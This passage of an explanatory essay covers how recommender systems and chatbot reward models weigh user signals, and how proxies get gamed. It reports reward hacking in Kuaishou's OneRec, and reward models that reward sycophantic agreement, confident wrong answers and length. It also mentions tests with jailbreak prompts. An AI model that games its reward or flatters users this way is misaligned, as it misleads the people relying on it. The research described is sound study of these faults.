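The other way is to update the proxy often. At each update, the designer includes the attributes that would bring the most value for the resources they use. In the example, these are initially revenue and engagement quality, but once all four attributes reach 5, further gains in those two are no longer worth the resources. Updating works if the system changes slowly relative to the updates and doesn't reduce one attribute without using the freed resources for another. Without the second condition, the system might cut diversity drastically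 for a tiny gain in revenue, and the safest choice would be to switch it off at once.

In the model, combining the two methods leads to the best possible state. In each round, the designer picks the attributes with the highest and lowest value per unit of resources and lets the system trade only those two against each other. In practice, it is hard to know what people currently care about most. Companies that revise their weights every few months do something similar, but if they judge each revision by the same few metrics, they can leave out the same things every time.

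### Weights that encourage useful effort

Effort to raise a score can be useful. A student can get a better grade by studying or by cheating. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) asked when an evaluator can choose weights that make useful effort the best way to raise the score.

In their example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. An hour spent preparing to cheat on the test adds 3 points to the test score, and an hour spent copying homework adds 3 points to the homework score. An hour of studying adds only 2 points to each. Cheating is therefore the quickest way to improve either score on its own. In the simplest version, where each further hour brings the same number of points, the incentives depend on the weights as follows:

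| Weight on test | Weight on homework | Studying | Cheating on the test | Copying homework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 40% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 20% | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

Students do best by studying as long as neither weight exceeds two thirds, because studying improves both scores. If the teacher relies too heavily on the test, students do better by cheating on it.

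If cheating added 5 points an hour instead, no weights would help. A student could replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating on the test and 24 minutes of copying homework, get the same scores, and have 12 minutes left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a more complicated formula wouldn't help either, because if any rule that rewards higher scores can encourage a particular mix of effort, a weighted sum can too. When every weighted sum fails, the evaluator has to find a different signal or make cheating harder.

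They also apply the idea to restaurants on a review site. A restaurant can pay people to write good reviews or to check in on their phones, but better food brings in both reviews and visitors. Balancing the weights on reviews and visits could make better food the cheapest way to rise in the ranking. For a video platform, the same reasoning favours combining signals that one trick can't raise together. A misleading title gets clicks but probably not good survey answers, and padding a video adds watch time but may annoy viewers.

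To find such weights, the platform has to know how each kind of effort affects each signal. Producers also have to know the weights. Kleinberg and Raghavan argue that secrecy is a poor substitute because people can work out a lot from the results and because it favours insiders. Creators usually have to guess at a feed's formula. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the theory to people who don't fully know either the rule or how their actions affect the outcome, but it deals with passing a threshold rather than climbing a ranking.

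### Users who react strategically

Users can also choose their reactions to influence what the algorithm shows. A fan of an obscure genre may like every post about it, including dull ones, to see more of that genre. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had deliberately reacted to something, or avoided reacting, to influence other people's feeds.

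Boutilier and colleagues had suggested that users may rarely behave strategically. The two claims are compatible, because someone who has done this once counts towards the 32 even if nearly all their other likes are sincere. A survey of 100 people is also too small to give a precise figure for users in general.

Fedorova and colleagues focus on organised campaigns, such as those by TikTok readers to promote books by marginalised authors. They model a system that predicts each person's tastes partly from the reactions of similar people, but can learn only the strongest patterns in the data. If a small group's unusual tastes form too weak a pattern, which may happen, the system will recommend popular items to that group instead of the ones its members would prefer.

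If enough mainstream users join a campaign to rate a niche item highly, the system can learn the pattern. The minority who wanted the item then start to see it, and under the right conditions nobody's recommendations get worse. But a boost that is too small has no effect, and if it is too large, the system may misclassify the campaigners as members of the minority. The platform can also benefit, because its recommendations become more accurate or because the campaign increases engagement.

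They tested the idea in a simulation using data from Goodreads, a site where readers list and rate books. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books, then retrained it on data in which 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books also added niche books to their shelves. Recommendations improved significantly for readers with the targeted niche tastes, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Few real campaigns could recruit 80% of mainstream readers, so the result shows the mechanism can work but not how often it does.

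A like from a campaigner is weak evidence of what that person wants to read. Campaigns could therefore make likes less "value-faithful", as Milli and colleagues call it, which would lower the best weight on them. Yet in this case the insincere likes improve other people's recommendations, so a platform that discounted them could make its feed worse. The platform would also have to distinguish these likes from coordinated negative reviews and bot activity, which also exploit the way one person's recommendations depend on other people's reactions.

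## Letting data choose the weights in recommender systems

Nobody can directly record what users value, so a company that wants to learn its weights from data has to judge them against something it can record. This may be a later outcome, such as whether people come back next week, or one reaction the company trusts more than the others. Some companies also train a network to combine many reactions into one score.

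### Fitting signals to a later outcome

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) compares people's reactions to Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. It uses a logistic regression that controls for how much each person used the chatbot that day. A thumbs-up ratio ten percentage points higher went with 5% higher odds of still being active, and a thumbs-down ratio ten points higher went with 7% lower odds.

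A designer could use the coefficients of such a regression as weights. Here they would be about 0.49 for a thumbs-up and −0.73 for a thumbs-down, so a thumbs-down would count about one and a half times as much as a thumbs-up, in the opposite direction. Meta instead trained its reward model mainly on a third reaction, love, partly because a review had found that people tended to use it for encouraging and positive answers.

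The regression shows that people who press thumbs-up more often are likelier to stay. It doesn't show that answers which earn a thumbs-up make people stay. To use signals in place of an outcome, a company needs the surrogate assumption, which is that a change to the system affects the outcome only through those signals:

P(return | signals, version) = P(return | signals)

In other words, once you know how a user reacted, knowing which version they saw doesn't help you predict whether they will return.

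An invented example shows how fitting weights to data can fail. Half of a platform's users have many friends there, write six comments a week, and have an 80% chance of returning next month. The other half have few friends, write one comment a week, and have a 40% chance. A line fitted to this data gives each weekly comment a weight of 8 percentage points. The company then launches a ranking that promotes arguments, and everybody writes one more comment a week. Based on the fitted weight, the return rate should rise from 60% to 68%. But people were coming back for their friends, so the extra comments have no effect on it, and the arguments drive away 2% of all users, which lowers the return rate to 58%.

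Accounting for the number of friends would correct the weight on comments. It wouldn't reveal the harm from the arguments, because that harm isn't caused by the number of comments. Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a proxy and an outcome normally rise together but a change raises one and lowers the other.

### Learning from past A/B tests

A company that has run hundreds of A/B tests can compare tests instead of users. Each test measures how much a change moved the short-term metrics and the long-term one, which companies often call the north star. The company can then look for the mix of short-term metrics that best tracked the north star across the tests.

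Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, did this with over 300 tests of a large recommender system at Google. Their north star was the number of daily active users in the last week of a 30-day test. They judged each candidate proxy by its correlation with the north star and by its sensitivity, the share of tests in which it showed a statistically significant change. Among 70 metrics, the more sensitive ones tended to correlate less strongly with the north star.

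They therefore searched for weighted sums in which neither property could improve without the other getting worse. This left a range of acceptable proxies, and staff chose the final weights using statistics and "other product considerations". In more than 500 later tests, the chosen proxy was 8.5 times as sensitive as the short-term north star. When the long-term north star changed significantly, the proxy detected it 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the short-term north star. The proxy never moved significantly in the wrong direction in these tests, though it occasionally did in other analyses.

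These weights belong to a metric used to decide which changes launch, so they affect the scoring formula only indirectly. But the search also found metrics that correlated with the north star but were too narrow for the proxy. Google added these as signals to its machine-learning systems, and several of the resulting launches improved users' long-term experience.

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, show that the best weights also depend on the size of the next test. They define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured change and the true change in the north star:

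quality = true correlation ÷ √(1 + noise variance ÷ variance of the proxy's true changes)

Noise shrinks as a test gets larger. In this invented example, the noise ratio is the fraction inside the square root:

| Metric | True correlation | Noise ratio in a small test | Quality in a small test | Quality with ten times as many users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 8 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

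Metric B is better for the small test and metric A for the large one, so a mix of the two should give A more weight as the test grows.

Noise that affects both the proxy and the north star can inflate the measured correlation between them. If the test group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, both metrics will look better even if the change being tested did nothing. In a simulated example from Tripuraneni and colleagues, the true effects on the two metrics have a correlation of 0.2, but shared noise raises the correlation between the measured effects to about 0.53. The researchers use a statistical model to separate the noise from the true effects.

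They tested the method on 307 past A/B tests, using some to choose weights for three metrics and the rest to check those weights. The weighted mix had an average quality of 0.30, compared with 0.28 for an earlier method with fixed weights and 0.26 for the best single metric. One of the three metrics had seemed sensible to experts but added almost nothing to the other two.

This approach drops the surrogate assumption and instead assumes that future tests will resemble past ones. That is reasonable for small adjustments to a ranking, but much riskier for something like Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions", which was meant to change how people used the feed. Google refits its proxy every five or six months, and Zito and colleagues recommend checking it against a long-term holdback that covers every launch the proxy helped to decide. They also advise trying larger or longer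 tests first, since a team that can measure the north star metric well enough may not need a proxy.

A proxy can be useful even when a test is large. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) derives a way to combine the proxy with the north star metric, using past tests to decide how much to rely on the proxy. It recommends running more tests with fewer users in each if the proxy is excellent and large tests are expensive.

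### Anchoring value to one reaction

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, used a single trusted reaction instead of a later outcome. They studied Twitter's notifications, such as a message that several friends had liked a tweet. Users could press "See less often" on a notification, and the paper assumed that nobody does so on a notification they value. They called this reaction the anchor and used it to estimate what every other reaction indicates about value.

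A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose users value half of their notifications and press "See less often" on 1% of all of them. Since they never press it on a notification they value, they must press it on 2% of the others. If they press it on 0.8% of the notifications they click, then 0.8 ÷ 2, or 40%, of those are unwanted and 60% are valued. If they press it on only 0.1% of the ones they retweet, 95% of those are valued. In general:

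P(valued | reaction) = 1 − P(anchor | reaction) ÷ P(anchor | not valued)

This shortcut works only if clicking or retweeting doesn't itself change the chance of pressing the anchor. On Twitter, people often opened a notification to find out what it was before they pressed "See less often". If this raised the rate of pressing it among clicked notifications to 1.2%, the formula would estimate that users value only 40% of them, and a click would count against a notification. At 2.5%, the estimate would be −25%, which is impossible.

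The full method therefore uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of which reactions depend on which others. It can recover value from the data under three conditions:

- Value affects the chance that someone presses the anchor, whatever else they have done.
- Pressing the anchor doesn't affect the other reactions.
- Once someone has pressed the anchor, the reactions that made them likelier to press it reveal nothing more about value.

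The researchers also have to supply some numbers. For example, they assume a zero chance that a user who presses the anchor values the notification.

They fitted three versions of the diagram to three days of data from millions of users. The table shows the estimated chance that a user values a notification after each reaction, starting from 50% before any reaction is known. A zero marks a negative estimate that they rounded up.

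| Reaction | Reactions unrelated apart from value | No link from opening or clicking to the anchor | Full diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click in the notifications tab | 0% | 32% | 65% |
| Open from the home screen | 0% | 44% | 69% |
| Watch the video | 0% | 25% | 77% |
| Click a link in the tweet | 0% | 32% | 84% |
| Reply | 36% | 57% | 93% |

In the second version, most reactions reduced the estimated value, because the model didn't allow for people who looked before they objected. Adding a link between looking and objecting reversed the result. Two versions that seem equally reasonable can therefore give opposite results about whether a click is good or bad.

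The full model also captured combinations that a plain weighted sum can't represent. Spending a lot of time in the app after opening a notification from the home screen raised the estimate to 91%. The estimate was only 64% when the same amount of time followed a click in the notifications tab, presumably because those people were already using the app.

These numbers depend partly on the researchers' own judgement. For one step, Milli, Belli and Hardt assumed that users valued none of the notifications Twitter had sent at random and half of those an algorithm had chosen. They call this step a heuristic that needs care. They also corrected the diagram after its results contradicted their expectations, which was sensible but made those expectations part of the definition of value. They checked whether the results were plausible but didn't compare them with survey answers, which they suggest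 as a further test.

The anchor also limits what the method can measure as "value". If people never press "See less often" on posts they enjoy getting angry about, the method will tend to count those posts as valued. The researchers rejected the favourite button as an anchor because people also used it to bookmark tweets or end conversations.

### Training a network to combine the signals

Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with about 400 million daily users, has gone further and replaced the scoring formula itself with a network. A simplified version of its old formula for live streams, as *Pantheon* gives it, was:

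score = (1 + P(click))^α × (1 + P(long view))^β + γ × P(effective view) + …

Software used past data to search for the values of α, β and γ that ranked streams most accurately. But staff first had to decide how much each kind of accuracy mattered. In the example, experts gave accuracy a weight of 2 for clicks and 5 for long views, based on their sense of business importance.

The network that replaced this formula takes the internal numbers the ranking model uses to make its predictions, along with facts about the user and the stream, and outputs one score between 0 and 1. The network is trained to make that one score predict all the reactions, and each reaction has a weight (w) that sets how heavily errors on it count.

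These training weights do nearly the same job as the old stated weights. For a reaction with probability P, the expected penalty for a score s is −w × [P log s + (1 − P) log(1 − s)]. Adding up the penalties for all the reactions and finding the score with the lowest total gives:

best score = (w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …)

With fixed training weights, a perfect network would therefore reproduce an ordinary weighted sum, with the same weights for every user. A real network can still beat the old formula, because it has more information and can correct errors in the separate predictions. But the training weights determine the balance between a click and a long view, and *Pantheon* calls them crucial to the result. *Pantheon* adds an automatic search for weights at which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Many different sets of weights can meet that test, so the search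 doesn't determine which objective should come first. Kuaishou reports that the new system increased the number of users who clicked on a stream by more than 1%.

The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a larger change to Kuaishou's short-video feeds. OneRec generates a short code for the next video, much as a language model generates the next word. A network like the one for live streams gives each candidate a preference score, and reinforcement learning makes OneRec more likely to generate high-scoring videos. According to the report, this score adapts to each user better than a weighted sum does. But the scoring network is trained with the same rule as above, so most of that benefit probably comes from better predictions and not from different weights for different people. Staff still adjust the training weights.

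In a one-week A/B test, Kuaishou compared OneRec with its old system. In one version, OneRec chose the videos alone. In the other, it generated many candidates and the reward model picked among them. These are the results for the main app:

| Metric | OneRec alone | With selection by the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.01% | +0.54% |
| Likes | −2.00% | +2.43% |
| Comments | −1.56% | +5.27% |
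| Follows | −2.88% | +3.24% |

The second version did better on every metric, but it differs from the old system in almost every way, so the gains can't be attributed to learned weights. A narrower test compared OneRec with and without reinforcement learning on the preference score. On the main app, reinforcement learning increased time in the app by 0.26% and the number of videos people viewed by 0.17%.

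Rewarding only one signal had a less balanced effect. When the team rewarded only the predicted chance of viewing and the system chose among 32 candidates, training raised time in the app from 0.10% below the old system's level to 0.39% above it. It also reduced the number of videos viewed, from 4.18% below the old system's level to 9.87% below.

The team also found what it called "slight reward hacking", in which training raises the reward without a matching gain in what the reward is meant to measure. Letting the system learn from its own latest suggestions raised the predicted chance of viewing by 5.6%, but increased the gain in time spent in the app only from 1.51% to 1.56%.

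*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) therefore compared the reward model with rewards based directly on what users did. Direct feedback raised time in the app by 0.299%, and the reward model raised it by 0.269%. The difference is well below the 0.1 percentage points that Kuaishou normally treats as significant. The report argues that direct feedback reduces reward hacking because it reflects real preferences. Direct feedback removes errors in predicting behaviour, but behaviour doesn't always reflect preferences, since people can watch a video to the end and regret it.

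Designers can also base the reward on whether people come back. *PrefRec* (2022) learns a reward from comparisons between stretches of users' histories. A script picks the better stretch based on how much users do in each session and how soon they return, so the people who wrote the script made the basic choice of what to reward.

### How learned weights compare with hand-set ones

In every one of these methods, people still choose what the system should aim for, but they make the choice in a different place:

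| Method | What people choose | Is there one weight per reaction? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-set formula | The weights and the metrics for testing them | Yes |
| Fitting to a later outcome | The outcome and the candidate signals | Yes, the fitted coefficient |
| Anchor | The trusted reaction and the diagram | No, the evidence depends on the combination |
| Kuaishou's preference score | The reactions and their training weights | Only in training |

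A learned system can respond to context in more detail. X can add a hand-written bonus for replies between people who follow each other, but somebody has to think of each such case. The Twitter model learned the difference between its two kinds of active time without anyone specifying it. This flexibility helps only if the standard the system is trained to meet is sound, because a network that is better at picking out whatever keeps people in the app will also pick out things they regret.

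Faults are usually easier to trace in a formula than in a network. With a formula, an engineer can break a post's score into its parts and see, for example, that predicted comments supplied most of it. With a network, the engineer has to change the inputs and watch the score, or wait for a problem to appear in the results. Kuaishou noticed that, without extra filters, OneRec showed many more videos from content farms, accounts that mostly repost and recut other people's material. The team manually added a rule that multiplies the preference score of such videos by a number below 1 when they exceed a chosen share. This cut their exposure by 9.59% and left viewing time stable.

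The content farms also suggest that learned weights don't prevent manipulation by themselves. If publishers learn to attract empty clicks, clicks will become a worse predictor of whether people return, and the next refit should reduce their weight. But publishers can profit until then, and may afterwards switch to manipulating another signal. An anchor is a particular weak point, because a group that pressed "See less often" on an opponent's posts could distort the reaction used to interpret all the others.

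Experience at Google supports keeping some human judgement. Zito and colleagues found that the best components for their proxy were intuitive measures, such as whether someone watched something satisfying after starting from the home page. People had come up with these measures, many of which engineers were already using informally, and the data helped to combine them.

A company can also train models to predict users' reactions but set the weights on those predictions by hand, as YouTube did in 2019 and X does now. If a reaction turns out to be harmful, as the angry reaction did on Facebook, staff can set its weight to zero without retraining the models. At Kuaishou, removing a reaction from the preference score would mean retraining the network that produces the score, and then the recommender that has learned from it.

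## What a reward model learns to weigh from human comparisons

Kuaishou trains its scoring network on what people do while they watch, but a chatbot's reward model commonly learns from raters' choices between two answers. The raters don't have to score either answer, so developers need a rule that turns their choices into scores.

### From choices to scores

The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a reward, r, and that the chance of a rater choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

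P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

| Reward of A minus reward of B | Chance that a rater prefers A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 98% |

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave the rater's choice. If the chosen answer's reward is 1 higher than the other's, the penalty is 0.31. If it is 1 lower, the penalty is 1.31, and the pair changes the model more.

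Only differences in reward count, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer about rice would change nothing. A reward of 3 has no meaning by itself, and the comparisons don't show whether a good answer about rice is better than a good answer about tax.

A real reward model has no readable list of weights, but a simple formula with invented numbers shows the kind of thing it can learn:

reward = 1.0 × (1 if correct, 0 if not) + 0.2 × (words ÷ 100)

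A correct 100-word answer and a wrong 600-word answer both score 1.2, because the extra 500 words make up for the error. The scores are equal, so the model predicts that raters will choose each answer half the time.

A mild preference for length is enough to produce these weights. A weight of 1.0 on correctness means that raters choose a correct answer over an equally long wrong one 73% of the time. A weight of 0.2 per 100 words means that they choose an answer over an equally correct one that is 100 words shorter 55% of the time. They may often be right to, since a longer answer can explain more. But the formula keeps adding 0.2 for every 100 words, even at lengths that no rater saw.

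### Why training exploits length

Correctness can add at most 1.0 to the reward, and the language model may be unable to produce the right answer, but it can always add another paragraph. Once its answers are as accurate as it can make them, it can raise the score in this example only by writing more.

Training can also turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Reinforcement learning for chatbots commonly includes a penalty for drifting away from the language model's earlier behaviour, and a number called β sets its strength. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the best trade-off between the reward and this penalty:

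new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

Suppose the language model was initially equally likely to write a correct answer of 200 words or one of 300 words, and their rewards differ by 0.2. If β is 1, the trained model will favour the longer answer 55% of the time, just as the raters did. If β is 0.1, it will do so 88% of the time, and it would favour the 200-word answer over a 400-word one only 2% of the time. The raters' preference is the same in each case, but the training procedure optimises for high scores rather than for matching how often people chose each answer.

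### Features that move together

Now suppose that in every pair the raters saw, the correct answer was also exactly 100 words longer than the wrong one. Their choices would show that correctness and the extra 100 words are worth 1.2 together, but not how much each contributes. The three sets of weights below fit such data equally well. The last column applies them to a new pair, in which the wrong answer is 500 words longer than the correct one.

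| Weight on correctness | Weight per 100 words | Predicted chance that raters prefer the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 77% |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 1% |

The developers would need pairs in which the longer answer is less correct; more pairs of the same kind wouldn't help. In real data, features are only partly correlated, so the comparisons narrow down the weights without fixing them exactly. But answers differ in many ways at once, and Lamparth and colleagues point out that several reward functions can explain the same choices, however many choices are collected.

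*From Lists to Emojis* studied lists, links, bold text and emojis, and found that biased examples making up less than 1% of the data could significantly bias a reward model. This probably happens more easily when the rest of the data contains little evidence about whether people like a format for its own sake.

### Raters who want different things

Developers normally train one reward model on choices from many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or what instructions they followed.

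Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of users lose 1 point of value when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 10 points. Users then gain 1.2 points on average when it mentions the grant. But the raters can only say which answer they prefer, not how strongly, so the answer without the grant wins 80% of the comparisons and gets a reward 1.39 higher.

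With more than two answers, an answer's rank can also depend on which others the raters saw. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, the share of comparisons an answer wins, averaged over the alternatives. They assume that raters compare all pairs equally often and that the model can give each answer any reward.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a short answer to a detailed one, and the detailed one to a rambling one. The other 40% prefer the detailed answer to the rambling one, and the rambling one to the short one.

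| Answer | Wins against short | Wins against detailed | Wins against rambling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Detailed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The detailed answer gets the highest reward even though most raters prefer the short one. If the rambling answer were not in the data, the short one would get the highest reward. A developer could therefore change what the reward model favours by adding answers that nobody likes best. Raters who prefer the short answer could also make it win by falsely claiming to like the rambling answer better than the detailed one.

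Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, to test the effect of mixed criteria. Raters had judged half of the pairs by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. The researchers trained reward models on these comparisons, then tested them on pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into helping with something dangerous.

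| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agreed with raters on which answer was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Distributional preference learning estimates a range of rewards for each answer instead of one number. The range is wide where raters seem to have used different criteria. A summary measure, r², gives the share of the variation in rewards that the answers themselves account for. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined value revealed the mixture, although the method was given no information about it.

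A developer can then cautiously score each answer near the bottom of its range. In another version, this cut the preference for harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4% and left accuracy on helpfulness at 66.2%. The method shows where people disagree, but not who disagrees or whose view should count. In the Pell Grant example, this caution could make things worse, because people disagree most about the value of the answer that mentions the grant.

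### Reading weights from labelled features

To find out what people favour when they compare answers, a researcher can label the answers for features such as length or friendliness and fit the Bradley-Terry model to those labels. This gives one weight per feature, as in the formula for correctness and length.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) studied chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers used 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful or more empathetic. The researchers then fitted a weight to each feature to predict which answer people preferred. The fitted weights predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs held back for testing, about the same as a preference model with 52 billion parameters.

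No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Its weight has the overlap problem described above, because the labels separated beliefs the user stated from beliefs the user implied, and the estimates for the two interfered with each other. Sharma and colleagues therefore reported only their combined effect.

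Many people have since assumed that raters simply like flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked this in *From Preference Data to Personalization* by separating agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. A language model graded each answer's agreement with the user on a seven-step scale. On 299 test items, its judgements of inappropriate agreement matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time.

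The researchers used three datasets: HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's data comes from a website where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for one, and Community Alignment contains choices made by people in five countries.

| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
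| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often appears where agreement is appropriate. This fits HH-RLHF reasonably well, where the gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and 3.4 for invalid claims about morals or relationships. It fits Chatbot Arena less well, where the gaps were 14.2 and 23.4. For Community Alignment, they were 4.1 and −2.3. A reward model trained on Arena votes could therefore learn a much stronger preference for inappropriate agreement than one trained on Community Alignment. Even a dataset full of valid claims carries some risk, because a reward model may learn to favour agreement in general.

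These gaps are simple comparisons, so they don't separate the effect of agreement from the effects of other traits that tend to come with it. If agreeable answers are also longer, length may explain some of the gap.

Chatbot Arena's leaderboard uses a similar regression to remove the effect of style from its rankings. The basic ranking gives each chatbot a strength and predicts votes from the difference between the two chatbots' strengths. Style control adds terms for differences in length and formatting. Suppose one chatbot wins 60% of its votes against another, which is log-odds of about 0.4, and its answers are 200 words longer on average. If every extra 100 words adds 0.2 to the log-odds of winning, length accounts for the whole lead, and the adjusted ranking puts the two level.

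LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that rankings changed when the site's operators introduced the adjustment. The operators had wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low. Arena, which now runs the leaderboard, put the weights on a common scale and describes length as the dominant style factor and formatting as secondary. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emojis and emotional tone to the adjustment. A rival ranking, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), also controls for how long an answer takes to load.

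Such adjustments can overcorrect. If a chatbot writes longer answers because it explains things better, treating length purely as style will penalise it for the explanations. Arena acknowledges that its analysis is observational, and that a positive tone may go with better answers for reasons the regression doesn't capture. Regressions on human choices also don't directly measure a reward model's weights, because two models can predict those choices equally well with very different weights, as in the example of correctness and length.

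### Editing one feature at a time

Researchers can find out what a reward model responds to by changing one feature of an answer and comparing the scores before and after. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness this way in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, with 100 questions for each feature. They scored the pairs with four reward models and asked three people to judge each pair.

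The language model that made the edits may have changed more than the researchers asked for. If it lengthens an answer and also fixes a clumsy sentence, a comparison with the original will attribute the effect of both changes to length. The study therefore had the model rewrite the edited version to remove the feature, then compared the two rewrites, since any general polish should appear in both. *RATE* (2024), which introduced this technique, found that single and double rewrites gave significantly different estimates. Even so, the edits can't isolate a feature perfectly. In one sample pair from Bharadwaj and colleagues, adding jargon to a sentence about exercise also lengthens it from 9 words to 15.

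The tested models, including three chatbots acting as judges, preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Overall, they disagreed with the majority of the human judges on 39.4% of pairs. The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for lists, since people mostly liked the lists too.

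The figure of 89.5% shows how consistently a model favours a feature, but not by how much. In the data used to train the reward models, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had one. A reward model that had learned exactly this preference, and nothing more, would still score the answer with the list slightly higher in every pair that differed in nothing else. The size of the difference in reward also matters, because training responds to it.

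More recent reward models have different faults. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them among the best available at the time. The test for length bias used school maths problems and paired a wrong answer with either a short correct answer of about 170 words or a wordy correct one of about 480. An unbiased model would score the correct answer higher equally often in both cases. An older model, released in 2023, did much better when the correct answer was wordy. Several of the newer models did worse when it was wordy, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above it. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the bias towards length, and seem to have overcorrected.

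All five reward models scored confident wrong answers higher than hesitant wrong ones. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Training a language model on such scores would reward it for sounding certain, whether or not it was right.

To test for agreement, the researchers added a user's suggestion, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, to questions that a reward model had judged correctly. They did not change the answers.

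| Reward model | Preferred the user's wrong answer | Preferred the user's correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (2023) | 63% | 60% |

Each model had already answered these questions correctly, so the first column shows errors that appeared after the user made a suggestion. The tests used openly available models and questions with known answers. Companies' internal reward models may behave differently, and the results provide little evidence about advice or opinions.

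Fein and colleagues also changed the reward models' internal calculations. They compared a model's internal numbers for wordy and concise versions of the same correct answers, found the direction in which they differed, and removed that component before the model calculated its score. This reduced the length bias in both the older model and the newer ones, and average accuracy on a standard test fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same approach failed to correct the models' tendency to agree with wrong suggestions. Every change that reduced this tendency also made the models agree less with correct suggestions or did other damage.

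The audit also found that each reward model gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text that resembled the writing of particular language models, a feature few people would think to edit. The average correlation was about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

### Letting software find the features

Labelling and editing can only test features that somebody has thought of. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method that starts instead from the choices people made. Language models derive principles from those choices, and AI annotators then check how well the principles explain the data. A principle might be "choose the answer that gets to the point".

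*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a later project on the same problem, relies less on asking a language model for ideas. It first turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to describe these differences using 32 features, of which about four apply to a typical pair. A language model describes each feature from five pairs in which it is strong, and a second model checks the description on 300 other pairs. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

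The features capture about two thirds of what an ordinary reward model can predict beyond chance. The table gives some results from subjective conversations, after the researchers filtered out questions with a single correct answer.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
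| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises practical steps over mindset | +17 |

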